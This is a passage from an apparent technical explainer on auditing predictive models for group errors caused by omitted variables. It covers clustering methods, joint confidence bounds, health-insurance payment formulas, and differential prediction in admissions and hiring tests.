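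"Reoffended" here means a new arrest or charge, which is a proxy for a new crime. Still, the direction fits other evidence. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that women are usually less likely than men with similar criminal records to commit a violent crime later, so scores that ignore sex can overstate women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women for this reason.

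### Learning groups from the outcome

Sex was in the records and easy to check. An omitted variable can also produce large errors in a group with no existing label, such as patients with high blood pressure and a long medical history. There are too many combinations of features to check them all, so the auditor needs a way to propose a manageable number of groups and then test them on separate data.

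Modenesi and colleagues build sets of similar cases, which they call pockets, in these steps:

1. Divide whole hospitals or other units into the development, discovery and audit sets described earlier.
2. On the discovery data, train a random forest to predict the outcome. Each of its 200 trees sorts cases into end points, called leaves, by asking about their features. The similarity of two cases is the number of trees in which they reach the same leaf.
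3. Link each case to the 30 or so most similar cases, keeping a link only if it is mutual. Divide this network into clusters, which become the pockets. Use as many as will probably leave enough audit cases in each.
4. Make a second set of pockets by weighting each feature by its coefficient in a penalized linear regression of the outcome and clustering the weighted features.
5. Freeze both sets of rules and use them to assign the audit cases to pockets. Cases that resemble none of the forest's pockets stay unassigned there but still count toward the overall error.
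6. Decide which pockets have enough data to test.
7. Measure each pocket's mean error, and the gap between demographic groups within it, with intervals that hold jointly.

Trees mostly split on features that help predict the outcome, so two patients who differ only in irrelevant ways still count as similar. The second set of pockets is meant to catch errors that follow a single strong predictor, which the forest tends to blur. Neither set uses the demographic groups or any model's errors, so an auditor can compare several models on the same pockets without access to their internal workings.

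The decision in step 6 follows a support rule. Each pocket, or each group within a pocket when comparing groups, needs at least 100 audit cases. For a yes/no outcome, the predictions must also imply at least 10 events and 10 non-events. When the cases are hospital patients, they must come from at least 15 hospitals, with no hospital supplying more than 20% of the cases. The rule doesn't use the audit outcomes, so nobody can use it to drop an unwelcome result. Pockets that fail the rule stay in the report, marked as untested.

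Modenesi and colleagues compute the joint intervals with a bootstrap, a method that estimates chance variation by repeatedly perturbing the data. Each of the 4,999 rounds simulates errors as if no pocket had a real error, using a random weight for each hospital or other unit that shifts all its errors together. The method then records the largest estimate in any pocket, relative to its standard error. A value that these maxima rarely exceed replaces 1.96 as the multiplier of the standard error in the intervals. Each set of pockets gets half of the allowance for false alarms.

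### Following the model's own errors

An auditor can also search for unknown groups by looking for patterns in the errors. The auditor trains a second model on half of the data to predict the first model's errors, then tests its predictions on the other half. Ye and Li did a similar search by fitting regression trees to their models' remaining errors.

Dominique and colleagues describe a formal version by Feng and colleagues. To look for under-prediction, the test subtracts the prediction and a chosen tolerance from each outcome. It multiplies the difference by the excess that the second model expects for that case, or by zero if it expects none, and averages the products over the test data. If the second model has learned only noise, the average should not be clearly above zero. The method fits several second models and uses the largest average. A significant result shows that at least one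 group has an error beyond the tolerance, but not which one. To identify the group, the auditor varies one feature at a time and checks how much the result changes.

Modenesi and colleagues compared the two approaches by planting errors in simulated predictions. The small errors were 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome, or 5 percentage points for yes/no outcomes, and the large errors were twice that size. They measured each method's performance with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method flags more of the affected cases and fewer of the others.

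| Where the planted error lies | Small error: pockets | Small error: search on errors | Large error: pockets | Large error: search on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous outcome, risk linear in the features | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| The same, with opposite errors that cancel overall | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Yes/no outcome, on a feature unrelated to the outcome | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
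| Yes/no outcome, at one end of a feature with high risk at both ends | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

The pockets beat every alternative in 12 of the 15 scenarios with small errors, and the search on errors beat them in the other three. With large errors, the pockets won eight, lost six and tied one. When the planted error affected only one demographic group, they beat the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios, lost one and tied one.

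Learning pockets from the outcome works better when errors are small because most of each person's error is then noise, while the features that predict the outcome are comparatively easy to find. Learning them directly from the errors works better as the errors grow, and also when the errors are unrelated to the outcome, as those caused by a software fault could be. An omitted variable helps determine the outcome, so learning pockets from the outcome suits this problem, provided the auditor has the variable or something that tracks it. The pockets can use features that the audited model lacks. No method of this kind can separate people whose recorded features are all the same.

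Modenesi and colleagues designed these scenarios, and the alternatives are simple versions of each approach, not published tools. In one setting, with 150 units of related cases, the audit flagged a mean error in 9.1% of simulations that had none, above the 5% target. Comparisons between groups did not have this problem, probably because much of what members of a unit share cancels out when one group's mean error is subtracted from another's.

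### Results on a care-management score and in intensive care

The main application is the synthetic care-management data described earlier, with the cost-based score mapped to a predicted number of chronic conditions. The overall averages were close, at 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But in the hypertension pocket, one of the five forest pockets, predictions were too low by an average of 0.78 conditions. This pocket held a third of patient-years. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the joint intervals run from −0.05 to +0.04 for the overall mean error and from 0.68 to 0.88 for the under-prediction. The second set of pockets isolated a more extreme group, the 3% of patient-years with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, where the average prediction was 4.3 conditions and the observed average was 7.7.

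The pockets also explain part of the Black–White gap of 0.65 conditions. About 49% of Black patient-years were in the hypertension pocket, where the score was too low for both groups, compared with 33% of White patient-years. This difference accounts for roughly 0.2 of the 0.65 if the other four pockets are treated as one. Most of the gap is therefore within pockets, and within the hypertension pocket it was 0.61. A model trained to predict illness had no flagged error in any pocket, and its intervals ruled out mean errors above 0.25 conditions in all five forest pockets. This application is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an evaluation of the original algorithm, whose maker did not intend the score to predict illness.

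Modenesi and colleagues audited the APACHE IVa score, which hospitals use to predict deaths in intensive care, on real patient data that could not support every comparison. The score predicted 11.0% mortality in 20,923 stays, and 8.1% of patients died. In a low-risk pocket with half of the stays, it predicted 5.4% against an observed 2.4%. In a moderate-risk pocket, they detected no error. They could not test a pocket of neurological patients, because one hospital supplied more than 20% of them, or compare Hispanic with White patients, because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in effectively about four hospitals. They added the analysis of mean errors after seeing the audit results, and they call it exploratory.

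### Bounds for many overlapping groups

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that takes a collection of groups as input, rather than proposing groups itself, and gives bounds that hold for all of them at once. The collection can be infinite, such as every age range. For mean errors, the method bounds the average of prediction minus outcome in each group (outcome minus prediction in the paper's notation).

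The program draws a new sample from the audited people, with replacement, and recalculates every group's mean error. It records the largest change from the original estimates in any group, then repeats this many times. The 95th percentile of these largest changes gives a margin for the whole collection of groups. Estimates for tiny groups vary so much that they would usually produce the largest change, so the method scales each change by group size, with a floor for groups below a chosen share, such as 1% of the sample. Each round uses the same resampled people for every group, so the margin accounts for overlap between groups.

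The guarantee applies to large samples. In simulations with 200 audited cases, bounds meant to hold jointly 90% of the time did so 81% to 87% of the time. With 1,600 cases, they did so 88% to 91% of the time.

Cherian and Candès also apply different standards to two tasks, certifying groups and flagging them. Certifying a group means stating that its error is within a limit. A false certificate could expose people to harm, so the method limits the chance of issuing even one. Flagging a group means stating that its error is beyond the limit. A false flag mostly wastes an investigator's time, so the method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. At a rate of 10%, an auditor should expect about two of every 20 flags to be wrong.

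They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, using every combination of race, sex and age group. Among people who scored 5 or more, the method flagged only three groups with reoffending rates at least 5 percentage points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. The analysis used the same faulty ProPublica data, but it found the difference between the sexes without anyone singling out sex in advance.

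The proof that flagging controls the false discovery rate applies only when groups do not overlap or when the measure is always 0 or 1, such as whether a person reoffended, so it does not cover signed errors in overlapping groups. Cherian and Candès still expect the method to work in that case, and in their test on overlapping groups with squared errors, it produced fewer false flags than the limit allowed.

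One suggested method for finding groups that nobody has named is to fit a regression tree to half of the audit data, treat each leaf as a group, and use the other half to decide which groups to flag. This leaves only half the sample for flagging but keeps the groups few and easy to describe.

Checking calibration at every predicted value in a very rich collection of groups is harder. Okoroafor (2026) proves in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that the number of cases needed to estimate a given model's worst multicalibration error grows with the complexity of the collection. Even with enough cases, the calculation can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. For some collections, training a new multicalibrated model takes less computation than measuring an existing model's multicalibration error.

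## Deciding whether a group error matters

With enough cases, an audit can detect errors too small to affect anyone. How much an error matters depends on what people do with the predictions. In the version of the cost example where both groups have the same ages, the mean errors are +1 ($100) in A and −4 in B. These errors have quite different consequences for a programme that enrols people above a cut-off, an insurer that is paid each member's predicted cost, and a clinic with a different mix of patients.

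### Errors near a cut-off and far from it

Suppose a care programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost above 26, or $2,600. The model's predictions average 24 in each group with a standard deviation of 2, so if ages follow a normal curve, the programme enrols about 16% of each group. Subtracting each group's mean error gives corrected predictions that average 23 in A and 28 in B, and the programme would then enrol about 7% of A and 84% of B.

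A correction changes a person's decision only if the cut-off lies between the old prediction and the new one. This is true for the 68% of B with predictions between 22 and 26, and the 9% of A with predictions between 26 and 27. If the cut-off were 34, correcting the same error of −4 would change the decision for only about 1 in 740 members of B. The auditor should therefore measure the error among people near the cut-off, which can differ from the group's mean error.

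The people whose decisions change also tend to gain or lose less from enrolment. Suppose enrolment breaks even for someone with an expected cost of $2,600, and each further $100 of expected cost adds $20 to its value. The members of B whom the model wrongly leaves out then lose $40 each on average, which is $27 per member of B. Wrongly enrolling members of A wastes $11 each, or $1 per member of A. B's error is four times as large as A's but causes 27 times the loss per member. A larger error changes more decisions and raises the average loss from each one, so for small errors the total loss grows roughly with the square of the error.

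*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on about 18,000 US adults to compare diabetes risk models with and without race and ethnicity. The model without them, which used only age and body mass index, under-predicted risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and over-predicted it for White patients. Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes.

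Guidelines suggest screening people whose risk is above about 1.5%. Adding race and ethnicity to the model left the screening decision unchanged for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients. If a screening costs $100, the better predictions are worth an average of $1.50 per person, with gains of nearly $8 for Asian patients, $1.60 for White patients and a few cents for Black and Hispanic patients.

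These averages include the many people whose decision stayed the same. Among the 16% of Asian patients whose decision changed, the average gain is about $48. Coots and colleagues also assume that detecting a case is worth 70 times the cost of a screening in every group, and they expect larger gains where the benefit differs between groups.

Their argument assumes that the cut-off is the point where screening breaks even. When places are scarce, the cut-off can be much higher, and people near it would lose a lot by being left out. Coots and colleagues estimate that if a tight budget covered only the riskiest half of Americans, the more accurate model would benefit minority patients about ten times as much. If the programme in the cost example has places for only 16% of the population, the model gives B 20% of those places. Corrected predictions would give B 88%, enrolling about 70% of B and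 2% of A.

### When predictions set payments

If an insurer is paid each member's predicted cost, its average gain or loss on a group is the group's mean error. There is no cut-off, so every dollar of error changes the insurer's profit or loss. In the cost example, the insurer gains $100 a year on each member of A and loses $400 on each member of B. It breaks even if its members match the population's 80/20 mix of A and B, but a competitor with a 90/10 mix gains an average of $50 a year per member without providing better or cheaper care.

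The Netherlands uses such a formula. Residents must buy basic insurance, and insurers must accept every applicant and charge everyone the same premium for the same policy. The formula compensates insurers for members with higher expected costs. Van Kleef, van Vliet and Vanhommerig (2026), in *Evaluatie risicoverevening 2025*, applied the 2025 version to costs from 2022 and linked the results to family doctors' records for about 1.25 million patients. They examined eight chronic diagnoses with statistically significant errors that exceeded €50 million in total under both the 2024 and 2025 formulas. Positive figures are overpayments.

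| Diagnosis recorded the year before | Share of insured people | Average yearly cost | Mean error per person | Total error, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 0.7% | €6,321 | +€1,194 | +€140 |
| Abnormal blood fats | 8.5% | €5,007 | +€112 | +€165 |
| High blood pressure without organ damage | 14.4% | €5,580 | +€85 | +€210 |
| Poor eyesight (refractive error) | 5.2% | €2,985 | −€94 | −€85 |
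| Gout | 2.9% | €6,903 | −€218 | −€111 |
| Other disease of the peripheral arteries | 2.4% | €7,924 | −€376 | −€155 |
| Personality disorder | 1.4% | €6,119 | −€438 | −€104 |
| Heart failure | 1.1% | €13,582 | −€524 | −€104 |
| At least one of the eight | 27.1% | €4,913 | +€19 | +€87 |

The errors nearly cancel across the eight diagnoses, and the combined error of €19 could be due to chance. Errors also differ within a single diagnosis. The formula underpaid by €1,663 for people whose doctors first recorded heart failure the year before, but by only €269 for those with an earlier diagnosis.

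Errors show much less of a pattern across whole policies. *Vervolgonderzoek constrained regression* (2025) reports that the 2023 formula on average overpaid for healthy members and underpaid for the chronically ill. Since 2024, the formula has been fitted so that the average error is zero both for people with high spending on medicines in recent years and for everyone else. Across 60 policies, van Kleef and colleagues found no significant relationship between the share of members with any of the eight diagnoses and the policy's average error. An extra percentage point of members with heart failure was associated with €1,130 more in average costs but only €10 less in the average payment result. Having many sick members is therefore no longer a clear financial disadvantage for a policy, but an insurer could still gain by deterring people with particular diseases.

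Studies from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States have found insurers acting to deter unprofitable customers (cited in Oskam, 2026, *Evaluating and Mitigating Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets*). One of these studies, *Do health insurers use target marketing as a tool for risk selection?* (Stolper, Boonen and colleagues, 2022), examined Dutch insurers. Dutch insurers cannot legally refuse applicants openly, but they can direct their advertising at profitable groups or decline to contract with good hospitals that treat many costly patients.

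An insurer can exploit an error only if it can influence who joins before the cost arises. Oskam tested this with Dutch records from 2015 to 2019. The formula relies on the previous year's care, so it clearly under-paid for people in the year of a new chronic diagnosis. If people who expected a diagnosis changed insurers beforehand, insurers would have a strong reason to discourage them from joining. People with a first chronic diagnosis did have 9% to 14% higher odds of switching than everyone else, but the excess came from common, milder conditions such as asthma and eczema. Switching did not clearly peak around the diagnosis, and people with new heart disease or cancer were no more likely to switch than others. The largest payment errors may therefore be among the hardest to exploit. The data record changes of insurer but not of policy within an insurer, so they miss part of people's response.

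In the United States, older and disabled people can leave the government's traditional Medicare for a private Medicare Advantage plan, which Medicare pays according to the member's risk score. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that Medicare will pay $615 billion for these members in 2026, $76 billion (14%) more than they would cost in traditional Medicare. It attributes $57 billion of the excess to favourable selection, meaning people whose scores over-predict their spending join more often. It attributes another $22 billion to plans recording more diagnoses, while other differences subtract about $3 billion.

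The estimate of $57 billion is strong evidence of a large group error, but weaker evidence that insurers cause it. MedPAC lists plan designs that deter people whose spending is under-predicted as one possible cause. Others are health differences that the scores miss and differences in how readily people seek care. The available data often cannot separate these causes.

The industry disputes part of the total. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the trade group Better Medicare Alliance, cites a government analysis that puts the effect of extra diagnoses on risk scores at only 1.5% to 2%. That analysis is relevant to the $22 billion but not to the estimate for selection.

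### The same model with a different mix of people

In the cost example, the overall mean error, in hundreds of dollars, is 1 − 5 × B's share of the population. It is zero when B makes up 20%, −1.5 at 50% and −3 at 80%. At a clinic where B makes up 80% of patients, the model would therefore under-predict by $300 per person on average, even though its error in each group is unchanged.

Staff who see only the overall figure might conclude that the model is outdated and add $300 to every prediction. That brings the overall error back to zero but leaves errors of +4 in A and −1 in B. A better first step is to calculate the overall error expected from the old group errors and the new group shares. If the observed error differs from this expected error by more than chance would explain, the errors within the groups have changed too.

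When one group's share of a policy's members changes, other groups' shares often change too. The Dutch formula overpays by €85 for people with high blood pressure, so an extra percentage point of them should raise a policy's average result by about €0.85. The estimate across policies was instead a fall of €2. Van Kleef and colleagues point out that policies that attract people with one chronic disease also attract people with others, though an estimate this small could easily be due to chance.

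In Medicare Advantage, the group error could change as the group grows. The share of eligible people in these plans rose from 37% in 2018 to 55% in 2025. Their members could come to resemble the whole population, which would shrink the error. But Medicare bases its payments on the people who stay in the traditional programme, and they could become less representative as fewer remain. So far, MedPAC has found that favourable selection persists in markets where more people join private plans.

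### Setting a tolerance before seeing the results

A tolerance is the largest error an auditor will accept. The auditor should write it down before anyone sees the group errors, because otherwise the model's owner can argue for a tolerance just above the largest group error.

Decisions without a stated limit are hard to check. In Directie Zorgverzekeringen's *Risicovereveningsmodel 2027* (2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament, the health minister decided not to add problem debts to the payment formula, despite their strong link with health. The minister cited too little improvement and doubts about the data, but the letter does not specify how much improvement would have been enough.

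**Outcome units.** The simplest tolerance is an amount, such as $100 per person. The auditor has to decide whether to set it per person or for the group's total, because the two can rank groups differently. In the Dutch data, the error per person is 14 times as large for dementia as for high blood pressure, but the total is larger for high blood pressure. Van Kleef and colleagues' limit of €50 million in total would flag an error of €20 per person in the blood-pressure group but allow about €2,800 per person in a group that makes up 0.1% of the insured population. They chose that limit to keep the number of groups manageable and warn that smaller totals are not necessarily negligible.

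When a cut-off determines decisions, the auditor can limit the share of each group whose decisions would change because of the error. The auditor can convert this into a limit on the error itself using only the predictions, before looking at any outcomes. Suppose the limit is 5% of a group. In the cost example, with the cut-off at 26, the model may under-predict by at most about $38 or over-predict by at most $47. With the cut-off at 30, it may under-predict by at most about $270, and no over-prediction could change 5% of decisions because so few people have predictions above 30. The auditor must recalculate these error limits whenever the cut-off changes.

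**Cost in each direction.** Over-prediction and under-prediction rarely do equal harm. Suppose each $100 of under-prediction costs a patient $10 in missed care, each $100 of over-prediction wastes $2, and the auditor accepts up to $10 of harm per person. The auditor would then tolerate errors from −$100 to +$500. This method is the most direct measure of what people care about, but it requires estimates of harm that others may dispute. The best target may not be zero. Oskam describes a theoretical model by Bijlsma and colleagues in which a payment formula should deliberately over-pay for high-risk people, who are less inclined to switch insurers.

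### One tolerance for every group?

A single tolerance is easy to explain and nominally gives every group the same protection. It also makes it harder to excuse a bad result for one group by claiming that errors in that group matter less.

The main argument against it is that the same error can harm some groups more than others. A group with many members near a cut-off can lose far more from an error than a group whose members are nearly all well below the cut-off. The choice of units also affects which groups pass. In euros, the Dutch under-payment is more than five times as large for heart failure as for poor eyesight, but as a share of cost the two are similar, at 3.9% and 3.1%. With a limit of €200 per person, the error for heart failure would be too large and the error for poor eyesight would be acceptable, while both would be within a limit of 5% of cost. The error for dementia, an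 over-payment of 19%, would exceed either limit.

For payments, each dollar of error has a similar effect on an insurer's incentives, so a sensible default is to apply the same per-person error limit to every group. For decisions that depend on a cut-off, it is better to set one limit on harm, or on the share of decisions changed, and convert it into a separate error limit for each group. The auditor should publish the conversion along with the limits so that others can check whether a looser limit for one group reflects less harm.

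A small group's confidence interval is often too wide to fit within the tolerance limits. Loosening the limits for small groups would let more of them pass, but it would also allow larger errors for the people about whom the auditor knows least. It is better to keep the limits and report that the data are insufficient.

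## Finding out whether an omitted variable is the cause

An error gap larger than the tolerance may come from an omitted variable, but several other faults produce the same pattern of opposite errors. The remedy depends on the cause, so collecting a new feature won't help if hospitals record the outcome differently for the two groups. An auditor can tell most of these causes apart by varying one thing at a time and checking whether the gap changes.

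### Six causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | What points to it |
|---|---|
| Omitted variable | People with the same recorded features have different average outcomes in the two groups, and the difference shrinks once they also match on the missing variable |
| Noisy feature | The gap shrinks when the auditor averages repeated measurements of a feature already in the model |
| Wrong functional form | A more flexible model with the same features closes the gap |
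| Biased outcome | The gap changes when the auditor uses another measure of the outcome |
| Selective sample | The gap changes when the auditor obtains outcomes for people missing from the records |
| Changed population | The gap was absent in held-out data from the original time and place, and refitting the same features on recent local data closes it |

Noise in a feature acts like a partial omission, so a noisy feature and an omitted variable both leave the groups with different outcomes at the same recorded features. Noise calls for measuring an existing feature again, while an omitted variable calls for measuring a new one. Noise that is the same for everyone also makes the model under-predict for the group with the higher true average, so the direction of the error is predictable.

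A changed population is easy to mistake for an omitted variable. A research report from ACT, which runs the US college admissions test of that name, found that shifts over time in colleges' average grades were a much more important source of error in predicted college grades than differences between demographic groups. If one college starts grading more generously, an old model under-predicts grades for all its students. In data pooled from many colleges, that would look like a group error if the groups attend different colleges.

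### Why the best model can perform differently

The table doesn't include differences in accuracy because they can occur when nothing is wrong with the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examined the best model that a given set of features allows. That model was not guaranteed to have equal average performance across groups in any of the situations studied.

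Suppose 20% of group A and 80% of group B are over 60. In both groups, 10% of younger people and 50% of older people have the event. A model that predicts exactly those rates has a mean error of zero in each group. But yes/no forecasts based on it are right for 82% of A and only 58% of B, because age doesn't predict which older people will have the event. B is harder to predict, and equalising the accuracy would mean making worse predictions for A.

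Pfohl and colleagues therefore compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. To check group B, the auditor weights each person by the share of people with the same features who belong to B. The weighted population then has B's mix of ages. If B and the weighted population still differ, age doesn't explain the remaining difference.

The method works for any measure that averages over people, including signed error. The table shows it applied to three versions of the example, with errors in percentage points.

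| Situation | Mean error in A | Mean error in B | Population reweighted to B's ages | Part of B's error that age doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same event rates in both groups, correct model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Older people's rate is 30% in A and 55% in B, and the model predicts 50% | +4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Older people's rate is 50% in both, and the model predicts 40% | −2 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

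The middle row shows the effect of an omitted variable. The model correctly predicts 50% for older people as a whole, but a variable it doesn't include raises the rate in B. In the bottom row, the model is wrong about older people, and B has a larger average error because it has more of them. A better model with the same features would fix that. A zero in the last column therefore doesn't show that a model is good, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that their comparison can mislead when a model fits badly.

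The direction of cause and effect also matters. Suppose a disease affects 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and in both groups the same symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. A model that sees only the symptom over-predicts by an average of 5.7 percentage points in A and under-predicts by the same amount in B. The omitted variable is whatever makes the disease more common in B. Yet the average prediction for sick people is the same in both groups, and so is the average prediction for healthy people, so an auditor who compared only miss rates and false-alarm rates would find no difference between the groups. Pfohl and colleagues call this situation "label shift".

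They also made the comparison using US census survey data, with people grouped by race and ethnicity. For predicting who has public health insurance, the recorded features generally did not explain the differences in performance, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. For predicting who earns over $50,000, the features explained more of the differences, and the improvements were smaller. An omitted variable is therefore more likely to be a problem in the insurance model, though the comparison does not identify the variable.

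The comparison is not very informative when the groups barely overlap. If almost nobody in A has the same features as anybody in B, a model can infer the group from the features, and its predictions already include the omitted variable's average effect. Selection into the data is a worse problem. The best model that includes group membership stays correct in the full population if selection depends only on recorded features or only on group. If selection also depends on the outcome, Pfohl and colleagues show that the auditor has to make explicit assumptions about how people entered the data.

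### Adding the suspected variable

The most direct test of an omitted variable is to add it:

1. Keep only the people for whom the candidate variable is available, in both the development data and the held-out data. Otherwise the two models will differ in their people as well as their features.
2. Fit the model with and without the candidate, using the same method and the same cases. Leave out any group indicator, which would close the gap on the fitting data whatever the cause.
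3. Measure both error gaps on the same held-out cases. The share of the gap closed is 1 − (new gap / old gap).
4. Fit the extended model again with a group indicator, and check whether the candidate still predicts the outcome among members of the same group.

Each person's outcome is the same under both models, so it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one model's gap from the other's. For a given pair of fitted models, the auditor can therefore measure the change in the gap more precisely than the gap itself. Refitting both models on resampled development data shows how much the change depends on chance in the fitting.

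Step 4 is meant to exclude variables that only indicate group membership. In the cost example with equal ages, the gap between A and B is 5 ($500) and comes entirely from the number of chronic conditions. Suppose the number of conditions has a variance of 2 within each group. The table shows the effect of adding each of three variables on its own. One is whether a person lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 10% of A and 90% of B, which has no effect on cost.

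| Variable added | Remaining gap | Share closed | Coefficient with a group indicator in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conditions | 0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Number of conditions, recorded with a noise variance of 1 | 1.6 | 68% | 3.3 |
| Whether the person lives in the neighbourhood | 2.3 | 53% | 0 |

The middle row uses the right variable, but noise in the records leaves a third of the gap, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that something else causes the rest. Neighbourhood closes more than half of the gap only because it predicts well who is in B. Among people in the same group, it doesn't predict cost at all.

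If adding a candidate variable closes part of the gap in error between groups, the candidate carries information the model lacked, though it may not affect the outcome. The amount it closes is a poor estimate of how much of the gap comes from omission, because the remainder could come from noise in the candidate, another omitted variable or a different kind of fault. When two candidates carry overlapping information, the share each seems to explain also depends on which one the auditor adds first. If each closes 60% of the gap alone and the two together close 70%, the first one added will seem to explain 60% of the gap and the second only 10%.

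Even if adding a variable completely closes the gap in prediction errors between groups, that variable may itself be the product of unequal treatment. Souto-Maior, Shores and Fish (2025) warn in *The Correlated Proxy Problem* that control variables can hide the role of selection processes in inequality between groups, using Black over-representation in special education as their case. The predictions can be right on average for each group while the reason for the difference between groups still needs attention.

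If adding a well-measured candidate variable doesn't change the gap, that variable is probably not the cause. If the gap widens, leaving the variable out was probably offsetting another error, and the auditor should keep looking for that error before deciding to omit the variable.

### Test scores, schools and grades

Researchers on testing have studied this problem the longest, under the name "differential prediction". If a regression of later performance on test scores has the same slope for two groups but a higher intercept for one, a single equation fitted to both groups under-predicts that group's performance. The signs of reported errors need care, since the College Board, which runs the SAT, marks over-prediction with a minus and under-prediction with a plus.

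In US college admissions, test scores and school grades usually over-predict college grades for Black and Hispanic students and under-predict them for women. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, analysed data from 176 colleges and universities, with more than 475,000 students in the comparison by sex. The size of the errors varied between samples, even after they allowed for sample size, the groups' average scores and other statistical causes. Omitted variables that matter more at some colleges than at others could explain this variation, but so could differences in grading.

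In the army data of Sackett and colleagues, adding an aptitude factor to a personality measure often changed the conclusion about race, so the choice of model to test matters. If an employer selects on both measures, a gap in a model with personality alone may have no bearing on the decisions. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021) likewise stresses testing the combined score when a strength on one measure can make up for a weakness on another. It also finds that the familiar differences by race and ethnicity persist across samples, so combining the predictors does not remove them all.

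Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential prediction for disadvantaged students and schools*, looked for the omitted variable among the characteristics of students' high schools. They followed 2011 graduates of New York City's public high schools who went on to the City University of New York. Once they accounted for school characteristics, they found no differential prediction by race or ethnicity among students from the same high school. Over-prediction was instead associated with the proportion of Black and Hispanic students at the school.

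Suppose a model over-predicts by 0.3 grade points for everyone from one set of schools and is correct for everyone else. If 80% of Black students and 20% of White students come from those schools, the mean error is +0.24 for Black students and +0.06 for White students. The racial gap is 0.18 overall but zero within each school. A correction by race would be wrong for White students from the over-predicted schools and for Black students from the other schools.

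The proportion of Black and Hispanic students at a school is unlikely to be the omitted variable itself. It could be a proxy for the school's resources, the courses it offers, or which of its graduates choose this university over another. The result traces the gap to differences between schools but doesn't identify those differences.

### Conscientiousness and women's grades

For women, the leading candidate for the omitted variable is conscientiousness. *Why Do Achievement Measures Underpredict Female Academic Performance?* (Mattern, Sanchez and Ndum, 2017) ran the refitting test on nearly 10,000 college students. The first model predicted first-year grades from high school grades and the ACT score. The second added "academic discipline", which covers how much effort students put into schoolwork and how hardworking they consider themselves. This reduced the difference in intercepts between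 men and women by 45% and explained a further 4% of the variance in grades.

The 45% could be too low, because students' reports of their own effort are a noisy measure. It could also be too high if good grades lead students to see themselves as hardworking, although high school grades were already in the model. In three other samples, *Why Do Standardized Tests Underpredict Women’s Academic Performance?* also found that conscientiousness partly explained the underprediction. Women scored higher on it, and conscientious students earned better grades than their SAT scores predicted.

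In *Why Women Perform Better in College Than Admission Scores Would Predict*, Keiser, Sackett and colleagues (2016) divided the outcome instead of only adding a feature. In one large course, they separated exam and quiz scores from points for discussion and extra credit, which depend more on effort. The ACT under-predicted women's discussion and extra-credit points but not their exam and quiz scores. This is better evidence of an omitted variable than a gap that partly closes when a feature is added, because a test that understated women's academic ability should have under-predicted their exam results too.

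Course choice explains less of the gender difference. When Keiser and colleagues added an index of how challenging students' courses were, the difference shrank modestly. Adding the average aptitude of the other students in a course did not shrink it. A summary by the British Psychological Society suggests that conscientiousness is one of many non-cognitive factors that matter at university, and cites the team's exploratory look at other personality traits.

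A candidate variable can also fail the refitting test because it averages together narrower traits that differ between groups in opposite directions. *Personality Aspects and the Underprediction of Women’s Academic Performance* (2022) divided the five standard personality factors into ten narrower aspects in a study of 5,400 students, and found gender differences in some aspects that were not visible in the broad factors.

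### Could noisy scores explain the pattern?

Noise in the test scores can produce a difference in intercepts even when true ability fully explains the difference in grades. Khani and Liang's formula gives the spurious coefficient on group membership as the product of the noise's share of the within-group variance in scores, the effect of true ability on grades, and the difference in average ability between the groups. If these are 15%, 0.3 grade points per standard deviation of ability, and one standard deviation, the common equation appears to favour the lower-scoring group by about 0.15 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.045 grade points.

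*Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) argued that statistical artifacts like this could explain decades of findings that hiring tests over-predict for minority groups. It based this on a proof and on simulations covering more than three million combinations of sample size, reliability and other settings. It also argued that studies routinely miss slope differences because their samples are too small. The median sample in one survey of 406 validation studies was 68 people. By the paper's calculation, even a study with 17,020 White and 1,212 African American workers had about a 10% chance of detecting a slope difference of the size found in its data.

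That last figure is a less serious problem than it looks, because when the observed difference is small, the chance of detecting a difference of that size is bound to be low. The study could still have ruled out a large difference. But their general point about small samples holds.

Others reject the explanation. *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems*, a dissertation of four studies, concludes that its analyses refute the findings of Aguinis and colleagues on both hiring and admissions. An older study, *Group differentiated prediction*, used data on Black and White students at 30 law schools. Over-prediction was smaller where the model predicted White students' performance more accurately, which is consistent with both noise and an omitted variable. The study also shows that selection on variables outside the model can cause over-prediction.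 For example, if a school accepts weaker essays from one group, the students it admits from that group will do worse than others with the same test score.

Noise is a poor explanation for the results on women. It would make the equation under-predict for women only if their true average on the tested ability were higher than men's. It would also affect predictions of exam scores, where Keiser and colleagues found no under-prediction. Noise is a more plausible explanation in the New York study. If scores are noisy, a model will over-predict for students from schools where true average ability is low, whatever the students' race. If average ability is correlated with schools' racial make-up, this error could look like an effect of racial make-up. Repeated tests, or a reliable estimate of the noise, would let researchers subtract the error due to noise and see whether any gap between schools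 remains.

### Kidney function with and without race

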